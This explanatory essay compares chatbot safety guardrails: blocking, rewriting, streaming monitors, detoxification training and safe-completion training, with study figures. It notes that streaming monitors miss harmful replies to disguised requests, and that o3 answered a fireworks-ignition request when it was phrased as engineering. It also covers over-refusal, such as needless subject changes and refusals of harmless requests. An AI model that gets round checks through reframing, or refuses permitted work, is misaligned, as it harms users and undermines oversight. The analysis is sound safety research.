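Suppose a chatbot drafts the reply "Only an idiot unscrews a tap before shutting off the valve under the sink." Blocking the reply removes the advice along with the insult. If the chatbot generates a new reply instead, that reply may give the same advice politely, but it may also contain another insult or worse advice. A rewrite should keep the advice, but the system has to compare the rewrite with the draft to confirm that it does.

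### Stock answers

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) tested blocking on a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. A classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's draft. If it flagged either one, the bot gave a fixed, noncommittal answer or suggested a new subject picked at random from 1,087 safe topics.

The main test used 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot into offensive replies. Raters accepted 55% of the unprotected bot's replies. They accepted 87.2% when the bot used the classifier and changed the subject, and 94.4% when the classifier had also been trained on such attacks. In a separate comparison, people found the protected bots about as engaging as the original.

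That last result probably depends on the setting. A bot that suddenly suggests paddleboarding does little harm in small talk, but someone asking about water on their kitchen floor needs an answer. Xu, Ju and colleagues also warn that a classifier with too many false alarms would spoil the conversation.

Blocking is still common. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding when automated tools detect a problem in ChatGPT.

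### Guardrails that correct a reply

Some newer systems try to correct a draft before blocking it. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university assistant that answers questions about academic policy. After the model drafts an answer, another program corrects minor rule violations and rejects drafts with major ones. A separate feature offers alternatives when a strict rule would otherwise lead to a refusal. This feature adds about 150 milliseconds, and the developers have left testing whether it benefits users to future studies.

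In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared correcting replies with blocking and retrying, using a tool they had built. They collected 4,276 replies from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tool scored each reply from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. The 426 replies with an overall score below 7 then went through three treatments, each with up to three attempts.

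| Treatment | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on five qualities | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the reply and try again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Have the same model revise it, with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Have a separate safety-tuned model rewrite it | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The separate rewriter fixed nearly everything but made the answers much less useful than the original replies, which had an average usefulness of 4.70. Its rewrites were also less similar to the originals (0.758) than revisions by the model that wrote them (0.872).

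The third column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which more than 80% of replies failed, often for reasons such as not citing sources. Without these three, revision was only seven points better than a fresh attempt. Revision also made 21 of the 426 replies worse.

The study provides little evidence about toxic language. Insults and prejudice would mostly count against safety and fairness, which only 0.9% and 3.3% of the replies failed, and 175 of the 426 low-scoring replies were answers to programming questions. The same tool also supplied the feedback and graded the results, and scores from its quick and thorough modes correlated only moderately (0.46). Still, the loss of usefulness is a good reason to have the original model revise its own draft before handing it to a more cautious model.

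### What the user waits for

Suppose a checker flags 0.5% of replies and a rewrite takes as much computation as the original reply. Average computation then rises by only 0.5%, but a user whose reply is flagged waits about twice as long as usual, or three times as long if the first rewrite fails and the second passes. Verma and colleagues counted attempts rather than seconds, and found a median of two for both kinds of correction and three for retrying without feedback.

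The checker itself may cost more than the rewrites because it has to read every reply. If q is the flagged share, r the cost of a rewrite and c the cost of a check, both relative to the cost of a reply, the average cost becomes

1 + c(1 + q) + q·r

The total includes a second check for each rewrite. With q = 0.005, r = 1 and c = 0.02, it is about 1.025, and checking accounts for four-fifths of the extra 0.025.

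Checking can also delay replies for everyone. Chatbots usually display a reply word by word as the model writes it. If a reply takes ten seconds to write and the checker needs the full text, every user waits ten seconds before seeing any of it, including the 99.5% whose replies are fine.

One option is to check the reply while the model is writing it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents a monitor that runs alongside the model and can stop a harmful reply partway through. It was trained on 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, with labels on individual words or word pieces. But such a monitor has to judge a reply before it is complete. After "Only an idiot", the reply might insult the user or explain why the phrase is rude. According to *FreoStream* (2026), monitors like this therefore block harmless replies on sensitive subjects and miss harmful replies to users who disguise their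 requests.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) addresses this by training a monitor, StreamGuard, to forecast. For each partial reply, the developers generate several likely continuations and score how harmful they are. With K continuations, the value that the monitor learns to predict is in essence an average:

forecast = (1/K) · Σₖ harm(partial reply + continuation k)

If three of ten continuations of "Only an idiot" had a harm score of 1 and the rest 0, the target would be the average, 0.3. On a test of partial replies, StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%. An existing monitor based on Alibaba's Qwen3 intervened on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%.

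Stopping a reply halfway is easier than rewriting it, since the user has already read the first half. A system could instead hold back one sentence at a time and rewrite any that the checker flags. For a ten-second reply of ten equal sentences, this would delay the first words by about a second plus the time for the check. But checking each sentence separately would miss harm that only becomes clear over several sentences.

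### Moving the correction into training

Developers can avoid the delay by correcting replies during training, so that the finished model writes better ones. Xu, Ju and colleagues tried an early version of this. Wherever a classifier flagged a training example, they replaced the reply with one of their stock answers, which change the subject. In tests on Reddit conversations, the share of the bot's replies that a classifier flagged fell from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the bot changed the subject in 66% of the conversations. In a politer set of conversations, it did so only 0.2% of the time.

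In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts a reply to a harmful request, criticises the draft against a written principle, and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised replies. Each revision is much like rewriting a finished reply, but it happens before the chatbot is released, as Verma and colleagues point out, so no user waits for it. Developers also have time to discard bad revisions. However, the training can't correct a toxic reply that the finished model still writes.

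*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* applies a similar idea to toxic language in a method called self-reflective detoxification. The model first continues prompts from ToxiGen and labels the expressions in its own output that are toxic. The most frequent ones form its "signal list", which had 50 entries for the main dataset. The model then continues 20,000 prompts while a program compares each new word with the list. When a listed word appears, the model checks whether the sentence is toxic. If so, it rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version.

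The list avoids a full check after every word, but the model never checks a toxic sentence that contains no listed expression. The method also relies on the model's own judgement of what is toxic. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged only 1.1% of harmless ToxiGen texts and missed none of the toxic ones. Yet the same model produced toxic text in response to 39.5% of the test prompts, so it was evidently much better at recognising toxic language than at avoiding it.

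The pairs of toxic and rewritten sentences then serve as training data for direct preference optimisation, the method that Li, Chen and colleagues used in their 4chan experiment. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

In this formula, w is the rewrite and l is the toxic original. π is the probability the model now gives a sentence, given the prompt, and π₀ is its value before this training. The constant β controls how strongly the model responds to the pairs, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1.

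The table shows what share of the replies to 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts scored above 0.5 on Perspective API. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on the ParaDetox and DetoxLLM pairs.

| Model | Before | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | The model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
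| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

Each model did best when trained on its own pairs. Part of this advantage probably comes from the prompts, since the models' own pairs and the test both used ToxiGen. But Perspective API was not used to create the pairs, which makes the test fairer than the one for CMD. In a direct comparison on Llama 3.2 3B, the toxic share fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with CMD and to 11.4% with self-reflective detoxification.

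Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU did not fall, although perplexity rose for three of the four models. The model's rewrites of ParaDetox sentences were less similar to the originals than crowd workers' rewrites were, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.93. A change in meaning matters less in a model's own continuation of a hateful prompt than in a person's post. For a factual answer, developers would still need to check that the rewrite kept the advice.

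### Polite but dangerous

If a user asks how to flood an upstairs neighbour's flat without getting caught, the chatbot might draft instructions that include a few insults. A rewriter that removes only the insults leaves the instructions just as dangerous.

A request's wording can also mislead a model. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused outright the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge mainly whether a request was harmful.

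For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training to judge the reply instead. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general, harmless information, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply then gets a reward of

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors range from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative. The table applies the formula to the request about the flat, with invented scores.

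| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The same instructions, politely worded | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A refusal with advice on settling disputes with neighbours | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Safe completion multiplies its scores in the same way as the joint score for rewrites. But the model learns to leave the dangerous part out as it writes the reply, whereas a faithful rewriter starts from a finished reply and is supposed to preserve its content, including the dangerous part.

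Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts on subjects related to illegal behaviour. They judged 90% of the replies safe with the new training and 87% with the older refusal training. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. However, an automatic grader found that the new version gave slightly more unsafe replies to openly malicious requests about illegal behaviour, though these failures were probably less severe.

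OpenAI still uses this approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the "safe completion rate" its main measure of safety on difficult prompts. The measure only checks that a reply isn't forbidden, so a flat refusal would also pass. OpenAI therefore tests separately for needless refusals, and reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgmental caveats than earlier models. Other developers are working on better refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the decision to refuse but steers the model towards explaining it and offering an alternative.

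### False alarms when most replies are polite

Current chatbots may seldom write anything toxic unless provoked. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent avoided forbidden replies every time on an older test of hateful requests. The company then built harder tests from conversations in which its models had done badly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 avoided forbidden replies on 86.8% of the prompts about hate in these tests and 82.2% of those about harassment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August versions of two newer models, reports 98.2% for Sol and 96.5% for Luna for hate.

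OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use. The rates also measure how often replies break the company's rules, not how often the chatbot insults someone who asks an ordinary question. The shares of toxic output in the self-reflective study are even less representative, because ToxiGen's prompts are meant to provoke hateful text.

A better estimate would come from ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations with an earlier model and have a new model write the next reply. In a related study, OpenAI had five models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and graded them for 19 kinds of problem. With that many replies, a problem that occurs in 0.003% of them has a 95% chance of appearing at least once:

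1 − (1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

As with filters for training data, most of a checker's alarms are false if toxic text is rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is toxic, and a checker catches 90% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. Out of a million replies, it flags 900 toxic ones and 3,996 harmless ones, or about 0.5% in total, as in the cost example. More than four in five rewrites would alter a harmless reply. If only one reply in 100,000 were toxic, the checker would flag more than 400 harmless replies for every toxic one it caught.

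When a chatbot blocks a harmless reply by mistake, the user notices and can rephrase the question or complain, but a rewrite can hide the mistake. Suppose someone receives a note containing an unfamiliar slur and asks the chatbot what the word means. The chatbot drafts a reply explaining that it is a racist insult, the checker flags the slur, and the rewriter changes the explanation to "It is an unkind word." The user never learns that the note was racist, or that the chatbot's first answer said so. A short notice that the system has changed the reply, with an option to see the original, would prevent this.
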